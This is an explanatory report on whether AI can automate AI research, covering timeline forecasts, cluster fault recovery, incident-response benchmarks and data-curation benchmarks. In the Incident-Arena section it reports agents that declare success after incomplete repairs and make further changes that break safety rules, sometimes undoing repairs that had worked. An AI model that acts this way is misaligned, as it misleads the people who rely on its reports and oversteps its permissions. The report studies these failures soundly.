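In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on it than have a team of the world's best researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

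Their first milestone compares AI alone with people alone. A lab could reach it and still get better results by keeping some of its engineers, so the milestone falls slightly short of AI that needs nobody to direct or correct it.

The forecasters reached their dates in several ways:

| What they extended or modeled | Estimated arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, rising in a straight line at the recent rate of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
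| Employees' own estimates of how much more they produce with AI | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Gain in research productivity for each point on a combined benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, in which better software alone can make progress feed on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Their own larger model, keeping only runs that match the present speed-up | February 2027 |

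The estimate in the last row becomes later if the forecasters also require runs to have a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026. This is because the speed-up in those runs grows more slowly between May and November than in a typical run that only has to match the November speed-up.

The employees' estimates show how such an extrapolation works. Uplift is how many times more a person produces with AI than without it, so an uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* how they use uplift to forecast the automation of coding. They estimate how long the quantity (uplift − 1) takes to double, then extend the trend to the level they expect at full automation:

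T = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at the milestone, d is the doubling time and T is the time left. Suppose u is 3, U is 33 and d is five months. Then u − 1 has to grow from 2 to 32, which takes four doublings, or 20 months. If engineers exaggerate and u is really 1.5, it takes six doublings, or 30 months. If they are right about u but the doubling time is ten months, it takes 40 months. So exaggeration matters less than one might expect, provided people exaggerate by about the same proportion every time.

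The forecasters previously relied on METR's time horizons, but they were unhappy with that method because nobody knows how long a time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. Many of their critics share this objection.

They have also moved their dates, first later and then earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. This change came mostly from METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which implied a speed-up that even the group's most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4 percent chance. The authors aren't sure why their model was so wrong. They posted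 the update quickly and warned that it might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

The methods agree fairly well, but they are far from independent. Several start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's own figures, so a mistake in those would shift most of the dates together. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, where someone sets the goal and the measure of success before work starts. To predict a superhuman researcher from that estimate, the forecasters have to assume that research taste improves along with measured progress. In the typical matching run of their larger model, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which Kapoor and Narayanan would surely dispute.

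Some people who share the group's general outlook are more cautious about the date. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was slightly less than 50 percent likely. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### The unmeasured skills are the hard part

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that agents have become very good at well-specified tasks, but they doubt how much follows from this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Narayanan, make a case that comes down to this:

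1. Automatic tests can include only tasks with a measure of success that someone fixed in advance.
2. On such tasks, agents can try many changes and keep whatever raises the score.
3. Much AI research has no score to raise. Someone has to choose the hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle the question, and recognize when an approach has failed and it is time to start over.
4. So better scores are weak evidence that AI will soon do AI research without people.

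The argument depends on evidence that AI can have one of the two kinds of skill without the other. In the team's test in mid-2026, agents running mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two research projects but wrote papers that the experts firmly rejected. A similar agent had earlier built and shipped an iPhone app by itself, so the team suspects that the agents failed because of the kind of task, not just its length.

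The team acknowledges that two projects are a small sample and that some core members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. It also says it doesn't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a score that someone has already chosen. This gap is serious because Anthropic's argument starts from the claim that most progress comes from incremental work. If that claim is right, agents might speed up AI development enormously even if they remain poor at writing original papers.

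The two sides also use "open-ended" differently. Anthropic calls a task open-ended if it has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. In its example, a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs until Claude traced the problem to an obscure debugging setting. Although the cause was unknown at first, it was easy to tell when the problem was fixed, because the jobs stopped crashing. A researcher deciding whether to spend another month on a weak result has no such signal. Solving problems like the crash is impressive and useful to a lab, but it only partly answers Kapoor and Narayanan's objection.

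Epoch AI argues more modestly that nobody should assume AI will progress on unmeasured tasks as it has on measured ones. It warns against "streetlighting", or extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure, named after the old joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. *Situational Awareness*, a well-known forecast, extended the growth in computing power and the improvement in algorithms by five years, to a point its author judged sufficient for an automated AI researcher. Epoch notes that such a trend doesn't show how much computing power it takes to match a top researcher. Epoch doesn't claim that the unmeasured tasks are harder for AI, and it admits that extending trend lines has worked surprisingly well so far.

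In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam looks at how people use AI at work. He argues that mechanical scoring selects for clear-cut tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents completing much shorter pieces of work than the forecasts predict. These data are useful because they cover real tasks, but engineers choose what to hand over, and they may keep back work that an agent could have done, out of habit or because they don't yet trust it. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has published less detail, while the AI Futures Project relies heavily on evidence about Anthropic. They may therefore disagree partly because they look at different companies.

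In a September 2026 note, Narayanan allowed that agents might soon overcome their weaknesses in creativity and judgment. He still expects a need for people, for reasons closer to what lab staff describe.

### AI multiplies engineers for now

Employees quoted in Anthropic's June essay describe jobs that have changed a lot but have not disappeared. One hadn't written any code for about five months. Another thought that people now have the ideas and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. A third said that on days when everything works, nothing they do seems to matter, but that when everything breaks, they realize they no longer know what they have been doing. METR heard something similar when it interviewed Anthropic's staff for its November report. In a passage thezvi quotes, it wrote that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although there were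 signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

On this view, AI does some of an engineer's tasks better than others. As AI makes some tasks less work, engineers spend more of their time on the rest. Each engineer gets more done, but the lab still can't go faster than people can choose the work, review it and find the chips to run it on. So labs will keep needing engineers, mostly to direct and review, until AI can do those things too.

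The best account of how this might play out comes from a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. The participants came from frontier labs, government, universities and civil society. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe four possible courses:

- **Explosion.** AI automates more and more of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and human involvement falls toward zero.
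- **Fizzle.** AI automates more and more of the research, but further improvements become so hard to find that progress levels off anyway.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI speeds up some tasks, and the ones it can't do set the pace. The name comes from a rule about the speed of computers.
- **Expanding pie.** Progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that only people can make.

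Engineers remain necessary in the last two cases. Under Amdahl's law, the same hard-to-automate tasks continue to limit progress, whereas with an expanding pie, the tasks that need engineers keep changing. For example, one lab employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built alone. Somebody then has to decide which ones are worth training on, a task that hardly arises when there are only ten.

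Toner and colleagues don't endorse any of the four. Participants with strong opinions mostly expected either rapid automation or an early plateau. The workshop took place more than a year before the latest evidence from the labs, so it is a better guide to the arguments than to what experts now believe.

Anthropic reports that agents write so much code that human review has already become a bottleneck, and that its staff have far more ideas and tools than they can follow up. Narayanan expects these limits to last. In his view, people can hand over anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, but will keep the essential, hard-to-formalize "interstitial" work between tasks. He says software companies where AI writes nearly all the code ship somewhat faster but still need engineers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) similarly argue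 that the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities will.

The software comparison is reasonable but not conclusive. Ordinary software companies have to find out what their customers want, and customers change their minds. Some of a lab's goals are easier to state, such as training a model to the same quality with less computing power. Labs can also automate some of the review, and Anthropic already has Claude check proposed code changes before they are merged.

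Limits on computing power or good ideas protect engineers less. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each step of AI progress has required more research spending than the one before. This is a reason to expect slower progress, but it doesn't show that humans must do the research. A lab that is short of chips might replace most of its engineers and still improve its models slowly.

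Anthropic accepts much of this view for the near future. It thinks that in the most likely next stage, AI will do most of the development while people set directions and judge results. It differs from Narayanan mainly on how long that stage might last.

### Where the views part

The main disagreement is over whether skill on well-specified tasks carries over to the rest of an engineer's work, and it might carry over to some parts but not others. When a cluster fails, an agent often has logs to read and a clear sign of whether its fix worked. Both are harder to get when a training run slowly gets worse. In data curation, small training runs provide a score, but it is useful only if it predicts the large run's results. The AI Futures Project and Kapoor's team disagree most directly about choosing experiments. The AI Futures Project treats taste as a quantity that rises with everything else,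 while Kapoor's team saw it fail even though the engineering succeeded. An agent could also read years of a lab's messages and code in an afternoon and still lack the knowledge that nobody thought to write down.

Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may not settle the disagreement, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, some saw a lack of general intelligence and others saw bad software tools. When AI automates another group of tasks, some see the start of a feedback loop. Others reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so automating them only brings AI closer to the next obstacle.

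Still, some results would be strong evidence against one view or another. If agents began to handle unfamiliar failures in large runs and to choose experiments that led to improvements at full scale, it would be hard to argue that systems trained mostly on checkable work cannot learn these skills. If benchmark scores kept rising for another year or two while engineers kept correcting the same errors of judgment, Anthropic's suggestion that taste is just another capability would be much less plausible.

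People also disagree about whether the tasks left to humans limit how fast a lab can work. Suppose agents do 95 percent of the work on every project, and an engineer has to review each one before the next can start. The lab can then go only as fast as its engineers can review, however fast the agents become. But a lab might reorganize the work so that it needs less from people. Epoch AI's example is a memo summarizing key takeaways, which human researchers need but AI systems might not if they can communicate in other ways. A lab would probably be much slower to drop the step in which a person approves a training run that costs many millions of dollars.

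## Whether AI can keep clusters and training runs working

During a large training run, a lab's engineers have to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. Ordinary software already handles most of the failures, and agents now help with diagnosis, especially when they can reproduce a fault with little compute. There is much less evidence that agents can deal with rare faults in a live run, where every attempted repair takes up time on the whole cluster.

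### Spreading a model over thousands of chips

A frontier model is far too big to train on one chip. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes training six open models, the largest with about 379 billion parameters. Training typically needs 16 bytes per parameter to store its value, the latest estimate of how to adjust it, and two running averages of past adjustments. For the largest model, that comes to about 6 terabytes. The institute's chips have 141 gigabytes of memory each, so the model would fill 43 of them before they processed any text.

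The eight chips in each of the institute's servers shared the calculations within every layer of the model, which required exchanging partial results many times per step. Only the connections inside a server are fast enough for that. Different servers worked on different batches of text and combined their adjustments at the end of each step. The servers also divided the stored parameters among themselves and fetched each layer as needed. The team had to split the longest documents among several chips. It decided against giving each chip its own set of layers because the chips would have spent too long waiting for one another.

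The best way to divide training among chips depends on the model, the network and the length of the documents, so engineers have to revisit it as training proceeds. However they divide it, the chips have to finish one step before starting the next, so a single broken chip can stop thousands of others.

### How often to save

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), drawing on Meta's 2024 paper about Llama 3, reports that the model's training on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or once every 186 minutes on average. Hardware failures caused 78 percent of the interruptions.

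Engineers limit the work lost to failures by saving checkpoints, so that a run can resume from the latest one. A checkpoint holds the complete state of the training, which *MoFa* (2025) describes as the parameters, the optimizer state, and the seeds of the random-number generators. Engineers have to balance the time spent saving against the work they would lose if the run failed between saves.

Suppose that training stops for s minutes to save a checkpoint every T minutes, and that something fails every M minutes on average. Saving takes up a fraction s/T of the time. Each failure destroys half an interval's work on average, which costs another T/(2M). The total loss is

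L = s/T + T/(2M)

and it is smallest when

T = √(2sM)

The computer scientist John Young published this formula in 1974. If a failure occurs every 186 minutes and saving takes one minute, T is √372, or about 19 minutes. Saving then takes 5 percent of the time, and redoing lost work takes another 5 percent. If the engineers saved once an hour, the two together would take about 18 percent.

The next table adds a save that takes ten seconds, and a cluster of 100,000 chips that fail at the same rate as Llama 3's.

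| Chips | Time between failures | Time to save | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 186 minutes | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 16,384 | 186 minutes | 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 4% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 8 minutes | 26% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 10 seconds | 3 minutes | 10% |

These losses don't include the time it takes to notice a failure and restart. If each restart took ten minutes, that would add about 5 percent on the smaller cluster and a third on the larger one. Meta kept Llama 3's effective training time above 90 percent, so its saves and restarts must have taken less time than those in the first row. Large clusters depend on fast, automatic recovery, and no engineer could recover a run by hand every half hour.

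### Finding the fault and restarting

Engineers used to do much more of this work by hand. In 2022, Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model it had trained on 992 chips. Over about two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team swapped out more than 100 machines. When the prediction error grew out of control, the engineers resumed training from an earlier checkpoint with smaller updates to the model.

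Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a similar job at the end of 2026. The company trained its first open model on 6,144 chips in 21.9 days, and the run recovered from failures 103 times. In half of the recoveries, the run completed its first new training step within 9.7 minutes, but the chips then took most of an hour to get back to full speed. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before reaching full speed.

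Software did most of this work. In the reinforcement learning that followed, on about 10,500 chips, Reflection recorded 99 failures, and the system recovered from 89 of them automatically. Automatic recovery failed in only two cases, and a person had to restore service. In most of the other eight, something else interrupted the recovery. Owen's interviewees were right that a machine could do this kind of monitoring, but much of it didn't need a language model.

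Engineers still had to work out why the run kept failing. When a network card broke, for example, the run often hung without an error message, because a bug in a communication library kept the error from reaching the training program. The job also crashed when access credentials expired partway through. For the last fifth of the training steps, the team relaunched the run with the fixes it had collected, including better detection of faulty hardware and a different checkpoint schedule. The share of time that produced lasting progress rose from 73 to 92 percent, so the same chips did about a quarter more useful work.

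Even a run that never fails uses only part of its chips' computing capacity. Beam's pre-training reached 21 percent of the chips' theoretical maximum when it was running smoothly, and 18 percent when the slow periods after restarts are included. To raise utilization, engineers look for what the chips are waiting for. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes how Meta finds a slow chip among tens of thousands. When chips exchange results, the early ones wait for the last to arrive, so the chip that spends the least time in these exchanges is usually the slow one. If the run stops completely, Meta's tool traces which chip is waiting for which until it finds the one holding up the rest, which takes under five seconds for 32,000 chips.

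Agents can take over the diagnosis after such a tool has found the likely source of a problem. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a monitoring system for clusters of more than 10,000 chips. The system's developers are trying out agents that combine its alerts with the cluster's layout and records of past faults. In early use, the agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few minutes, but as of June 2026, engineers still had to confirm the root cause.

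### Loss spikes

Training can go wrong even when every chip works. Sometimes the loss, or the model's prediction error, suddenly jumps, and engineers have to decide whether to ignore it. The K2-Horizon team found that these spikes were common and mostly brief. In the first phase of training its largest model, half of them lasted four steps or fewer.

The team wrote a simple program to deal with serious loss spikes. Every 30 minutes, it reads the last 35 minutes of the loss, which was normally about 0.9. If ten steps in a row are above 0.97 and at least one is above 1.2, the program restarts the run from the last checkpoint before the spike. The two thresholds replace some of an engineer's judgment about which fluctuations are harmless, but somebody has to reset them whenever the normal loss changes.

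This worked until the run reached step 199,555, where the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, but the loss spiked again at almost the same place, then and on most later attempts. The engineers got past this spike by going back to step 196,000, but new spikes appeared a little further on. The run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times and moved on only after a rollback to step 200,000. If the half-hourly check triggered all those restarts, the run would have spent most of a day on the same few steps.

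The team had deliberately put no limit on repeated restarts, so that a loop like this would alert an engineer, who would decide how far to go back. An agent could surely count the repeats, and even a fixed rule that went back twice as far each time might have ended the loop sooner. Explaining the spikes is harder. *K2-Horizon* suggests that they continued late into training because the team kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, at its peak. An agent could propose the same explanation, but testing it would take another long run. The team also looked for an early warning in the size of the adjustments. They found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, and that signal may be part of the spike itself.

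In *AI Training Manager*, Rao and Advani (2026) let a language model monitor and adjust a training run in progress. They set up a small text model to overfit, meaning it would get worse on new text as it memorized its training data. With the language model's interventions, the final error on new text was 54 percent lower than with none. This shows that a language model can respond sensibly to a live run, but an engineer would also have done better than no intervention. The researchers also chose failures that were easy to interpret, so the result is little evidence of how a language model would handle a problem whose cause nobody knows.

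### Silent errors

The loss can also fall normally while the run trains the wrong model. A team at Amazon looked for such errors using checks that agents run. Each check compares one part of the training with a trusted reference, such as the model's official code. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September and October 2026 these checks found 61 problems across five recent open models and three training frameworks, the software that runs the training. Thirty-two of the problems were silent.

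In one case, the software loaded some of the matrices in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with their rows and columns swapped. The matrices were square, so they still fit and nothing crashed. Training began with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell, as it does in a normal run. In another case, training ignored the token that ends a reply, so the model didn't learn when to stop.

A coding agent chooses which settings to test, runs the checks and traces each failure to its cause. It looks for small tests before it uses the whole system. When a run on eight servers ran out of memory, the agent reproduced the error on one server in about three minutes. It found the operation responsible in the code and derived a formula that exactly matched all 16 of the failed memory requests. Wen and colleagues cite an average of 34.7 hours for diagnosing an escalated training failure on one production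 platform. The agent's work is still impressive, although those failures were probably harder on average.

A person approves the agent's plan, decides on critical changes and confirms every problem, which puts the work at about level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. The agent also has a reference that gives the right answer for each part, so it can keep looking for problems until the two agree. An engineer with a failing run often has no such reference. For one of the five models, the team had no suitable reference for the layers, so that check did not show whether they were correct.

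### Public tests of this work

In the most common public tests, agents write kernels, small programs that each carry out a single operation on a chip. KernelBench established this format with 250 tasks at three levels of difficulty, according to *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026). More recent tests use operations from real models, and *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) scores the kernels against the physical limits of the hardware.

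A faster kernel doesn't necessarily make the whole model much faster. *FastKernels* (2026) put agents' kernels back into the models they came from, and speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times shrank to at most 1.25 times. This is partly because each operation takes up only part of the running time. If an operation takes 20 percent of the running time and an agent makes it five times faster, the whole program gets only 1.19 times faster. Also, only 20 percent of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly in the full model without changes. High scores on isolated code, including the training-script speed test that Anthropic gives its models, are therefore weak evidence that an agent can make a large run faster.

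*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) asks agents to write code that runs on up to 16 chips in four servers. With some hints, Alibaba's small Qwen3.8-27B wrote code that ran faster than the distributed version built into PyTorch, the standard software for training, in eight of its 11 answers. Code from two other models reached only 20 to 50 percent of PyTorch's speed.

*InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a lab engineer's work. It asks agents to reproduce 36 real changes to widely used software for training, reinforcement learning and serving models. Each change covers 17 files on average, and agents had up to two and a half hours and a server with eight chips. In October 2026, the best of six models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, completed 14 of the 36 changes, including ten of the 19 to training software. On software for serving models, every agent completed just one task in ten.

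The agents often failed because their code didn't fit the rest of the program or didn't achieve the purpose of the change. One task was to send only the parameters that had changed since the last update, but a solution could pass the project's own tests while sending 65,536 values when only 655 had changed. The agents wrote thousands of checks for their own code, but fewer than 2 percent measured memory, time or traffic. When Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol written advice about such mistakes, it solved ten of the training tasks instead of eight. Some of this weakness may therefore come from habits that a lab can correct with instructions, though a gain of two tasks is weak evidence.

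### Repairing systems while they run

Incident-response tests put an agent into a running system and break something. *SREGym* (2026) has 90 such failures for the agent to diagnose and repair. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) has only 20 but checks the repairs more strictly. The system has to work under continuing traffic after the agent finishes, the repair has to survive a restart or a repeat of the original trigger, and the agent must not damage data or change settings it has no permission to touch.

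GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in October 2026, with 64.3 percent at its best setting. Averaged over all settings, it scored 59 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54 percent. Letting models reason longer helped little. The eight models with five settings averaged 39 percent at the lowest setting and 44 percent at the highest.

The agents usually found something useful to do within a few minutes, and in 55 percent of attempts they took every action in the reference solution. Yet 41 percent of those attempts failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the system had recovered, for example while a backlog of work was still waiting. In most of the others, it made a further change that broke a safety rule, sometimes by undoing a repair that had worked. Agents declared success after most of their incomplete repairs. An engineer who relied on such an agent at night would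 therefore have to check whether the problem was gone, and that checking is a good part of the job.

Fu and colleagues didn't test people on their incidents, but they cite a database repair test in which human administrators safely fixed 93 percent of the problems and the best automated system fixed 18 percent. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, tested agents on 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems and found that the agents often showed "tunnel vision" when looking for the cause. That would waste a lot of time in a training run, where the first plausible explanation may be wrong and each test takes an hour.

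### What the tests leave out

None of these tests is close to the size of a frontier run. The systems in Incident-Arena are business applications that run on a single rented server without AI chips. The largest test of distributed code uses 16 chips, and Amazon's checks covered runs of up to 128. Some faults appear only in larger systems. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 chips in which storage became a bottleneck when 60 servers worked together, although tests on two to four servers had shown no problem. An agent that looks for the smallest version of a fault, as Amazon's does, could miss this bottleneck.

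Skill with web applications may not carry over either. *Beyond Microservices* (Scheinert, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested established methods for diagnosing web services on a system that serves a language model, and found that they didn't generalize. Those methods are less flexible than an agent, so the result is a reason for caution rather than evidence that agents would fail.

Test designers also tend to leave out the strangest faults, because they need faults they can produce on demand. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) is more realistic than most tests in that faults arrive continuously and without announcement, so the agent has to notice them. But a fault enters its catalog only if the designers can reproduce it and the system recovers afterward. In a real cluster, engineers may have too little evidence to reproduce a fault. The engineers who studied the 504-chip cluster had 751 measurements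 but only ten identified chip failures in their sample, and no single measurement gave a consistent warning.

An agent in a test can break things without consequences. At $2 per chip-hour, Beam's 6,144 chips would cost about $12,000 an hour. If an agent had five theories about a fault and tested each with a restart, the run would spend about five hours stopped or below full speed. A good engineer may instead leave a run with a minor fault alone, or wait for a planned pause to try a fix. Few public tests reward this restraint.

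In other ways, the tests may understate what agents could do inside a lab. Incident-Arena gives an agent an hour, narrow permissions and no history of the system. A lab could give it tools like Meta's and years of incident reports, and let it watch a run from the start.

### Two repairs at Anthropic

Anthropic's June essay describes two repairs on the company's own systems. In one, tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude changed one setting at a time until it traced the crashes to a debugging flag, then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

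Unlike the public tests, this case involved a live system at a frontier lab and a cause that nobody had planted. It also suited an agent, because the crash was frequent enough that Claude could reproduce it to test each new theory. That would not be possible with a fault that hits one huge run once every three weeks. The comparison with two to three days is the company's estimate, since nobody solved the same problem without Claude.

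In the second case, in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of API errors (failed requests between programs) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. The drop in errors is better evidence than the estimate because Anthropic can count errors, though it doesn't say how common they were before the fixes. Anthropic also says the work would not have happened without Claude. If so, Claude added to the engineers' output rather than replacing work they would have done.

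Both examples show that Claude can sometimes do in hours what takes engineers days, but Anthropic chose them and had an incentive to choose good ones. If an agent could fix only 60 percent of incidents, roughly what the best models manage in Incident-Arena, the company would still have 300 successes to pick from after 500 incidents, and the best of them would look much like these. To decide whether Claude could be on call alone, a lab would also need to know how often it fails and how often it makes things worse.

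## Whether AI can curate training data

Data curation is easier to test than live operations because an agent can usually train a small model on the data it chose, see the score and try again. An engineer with a failing run on thousands of chips rarely gets that chance. In several benchmarks from 2026, agents matched published human methods at selecting data. They had much more trouble improving models that were already good, and the benchmarks leave out a lot of what a lab's data teams do.

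### The operations

Data curation covers the work between finding raw material and feeding it to a model. A team that wants to improve a model's mathematics might do all of the following:

- Sourcing: find textbooks, forum answers and existing datasets.
- Deduplication: remove copies and near-copies, so that the model doesn't see one popular problem 400 times.
- Filtering: throw out text that is garbled, wrong or too easy.
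- Mixing: decide what share of the training each source gets.
- Rewriting: have a language model turn a terse solution into a clear explanation.
- Synthetic generation: have a language model write new problems and solutions, and keep the ones that pass a check.
- Checking for leaked test questions: remove anything that overlaps with the tests that will measure the model.

A model can look better than it is if its training data contains test questions. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, researchers put five copies of some test questions into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training set. Scores jumped, then the advantage shrank as training continued on other text. A leak during fine-tuning probably distorts scores more, because little or no training on clean data follows it.

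A competent programmer can carry out most of these operations. Knowing which ones to use is harder, because a method that works on one dataset may fail on another. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested DSIR, which selects text that resembles the target tests. DSIR helped a little when used to fine-tune a model to answer questions about images, but filtering image captions with it for a different model gave worse results than no filtering.

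The choices also affect one another. A filter that keeps mostly long answers also changes the mixture if one source has longer answers than the rest. A team mixing only five sources, in steps of 10 percent, has 1,001 mixtures to choose from. It can't train a model on each, and chance differences between training runs can hide the difference between two good mixtures. So engineers guess at a mixture, train a model on it, and use the results to guess at a better one.

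### Choosing examples from a fixed pool

DataComp, from 2023, and its 2024 successor for language models, DataComp-LM, measured curation by having all entrants train the same model in the same way, so any difference in score came from the data. Entrants submitted a finished selection, and the benchmarks didn't record how they had arrived at it. In June 2026, Kang's team released Curation-Bench, which also keeps the training fixed but has an agent do the whole search for a good selection.

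In the main task, the agent may use 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000, most of them questions and answers about images. The agent can inspect the pool and write scripts, but it can't change the model, the training recipe or the tests. The benchmark's software checks each selection for overlap with the test questions, fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on the selected examples, and returns the model's scores on eight tests. The agent has ten rounds and is scored on its best one.

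Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 33.7 when it ran on Claude Opus 4.7, averaged over three sessions. The model scored 28.8 before any fine-tuning and 37.1 after fine-tuning on the whole pool. The agent therefore recovered this share of the gain:

(33.7 − 28.8) / (37.1 − 28.8) = 4.9 / 8.3 = 59%

It did so with 1.5 percent of the data. The next table compares this with other ways of choosing 10,000 examples.

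| How the examples were chosen | Score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random, average of ten runs | 31.9 | 37% |
| At random, best of ten runs | 32.5 | 45% |
| ARDS, a published method | 33.2 | 53% |
| ICONS, a published method | 33.3 | 54% |
| LESS, a published method | 33.6 | 58% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 | 54% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 | 59% |

Choosing examples at random already recovers 37 percent, so much of the gain comes from fine-tuning on any examples of this kind. The agent also kept the best of ten attempts, so the fairer comparison is with the best of ten random selections. Claude's choices beat that baseline by about 14 percentage points.

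That is still as good as the published methods. LESS, the strongest of them, selects examples by estimating how much each would help on the target tests, and its selection took about as much computing power as ten rounds by an agent. The agents also handled the mechanical part reliably, causing fewer than ten crashes in more than 500 rounds.

Claude did even better on a small task from DataComp, in which it filtered pairs of images and captions for a model that learns to match the two. A model trained on the pairs it kept averaged 0.166 over 38 tests, compared with 0.147 for the best published filter and 0.134 for the unfiltered data.

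Kang and colleagues didn't give a human engineer the same ten rounds. An engineer who adjusted LESS after seeing its scores might have beaten both the original method and the agent. The agents also received scores from the same eight tests used to judge them, so some of their advantage may not carry over to other tests.

### Small changes to one idea

In the first round of one session, Claude balanced the sources, added more images containing text, and dropped the examples without images, and scored 33.06. In the second, it favored long answers, and the score fell. After that, it mostly adjusted how many examples to take from each source, and its best score rose to 33.23, then 33.63, 33.70 and 33.74. The last two gains were 0.07 and 0.04, while the scores of random selections had a standard deviation of 0.3, so Claude may have been following random variation.

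Across the three sessions, only 27 percent of rounds tried a new kind of policy, such as selecting examples by difficulty instead of adjusting each source's share of the data. A Claude model judged which rounds counted as new, and there is no comparable figure for human engineers, who might try new kinds of policy no more often. Staying close to a policy that works is also a sensible way to get a good score when few rounds are left, because a small change usually keeps most of the progress so far, while a new method takes more work and may fail.

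Kang's team then tested four kinds of extra guidance. A list of possible strategies and summaries of research papers changed the agent's written plans more than its actions, and neither raised the best score. In a stricter version, the agent had to state a hypothesis and cite evidence before each change. It cited evidence in 91 percent of rounds, up from 57 percent, but its average score fell to 32.9.

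The best result came from making the agent pick a published method in every round, adapt it to the data and run it. The share of rounds with a new kind of policy rose to 67 percent. In one session, the agent selected examples on which the model made large errors, since the model may learn the most from these, and then removed the most extreme ones, which were likely to be garbled. This scored 34.9, compared with 34.5 for ICONS, which used ten times as much data.

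But the average under this rule was only 34.0, and the worst session scored 32.6, about the same as a lucky random selection. The rule seems to have made a breakthrough possible but not likely. That may be enough for a lab, which can run many sessions and keep the best one, as long as it has a trustworthy test to identify it. Longer sessions also helped, and average scores were still rising at 50 rounds.

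Agents also show habits when they can look for data themselves. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) let agents download datasets from Hugging Face, a website where people share models and data. They defined the overlap between two runs as the number of datasets that both used divided by the number that either used. The overlap averaged 0.24 for runs of the same agent and 0.07 for runs of different agents. If each run used ten datasets, two runs of the same agent would share about four, and runs of different agents about one. Runs of one agent overlapped no more when they were improving the same model than when they were improving different ones, so the agents seem to have chosen data largely by preference, with little regard to what each model needed. They also added fewer new datasets in later rounds.

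### Raw models and capable ones

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) gives agents more freedom. The agent gets a small base model, one target test, one H100 chip and ten hours. It can search the internet for data and train the model using any method. The benchmark combines four base models with seven tests covering mathematics, science, coding, tool use, creative writing and health advice.

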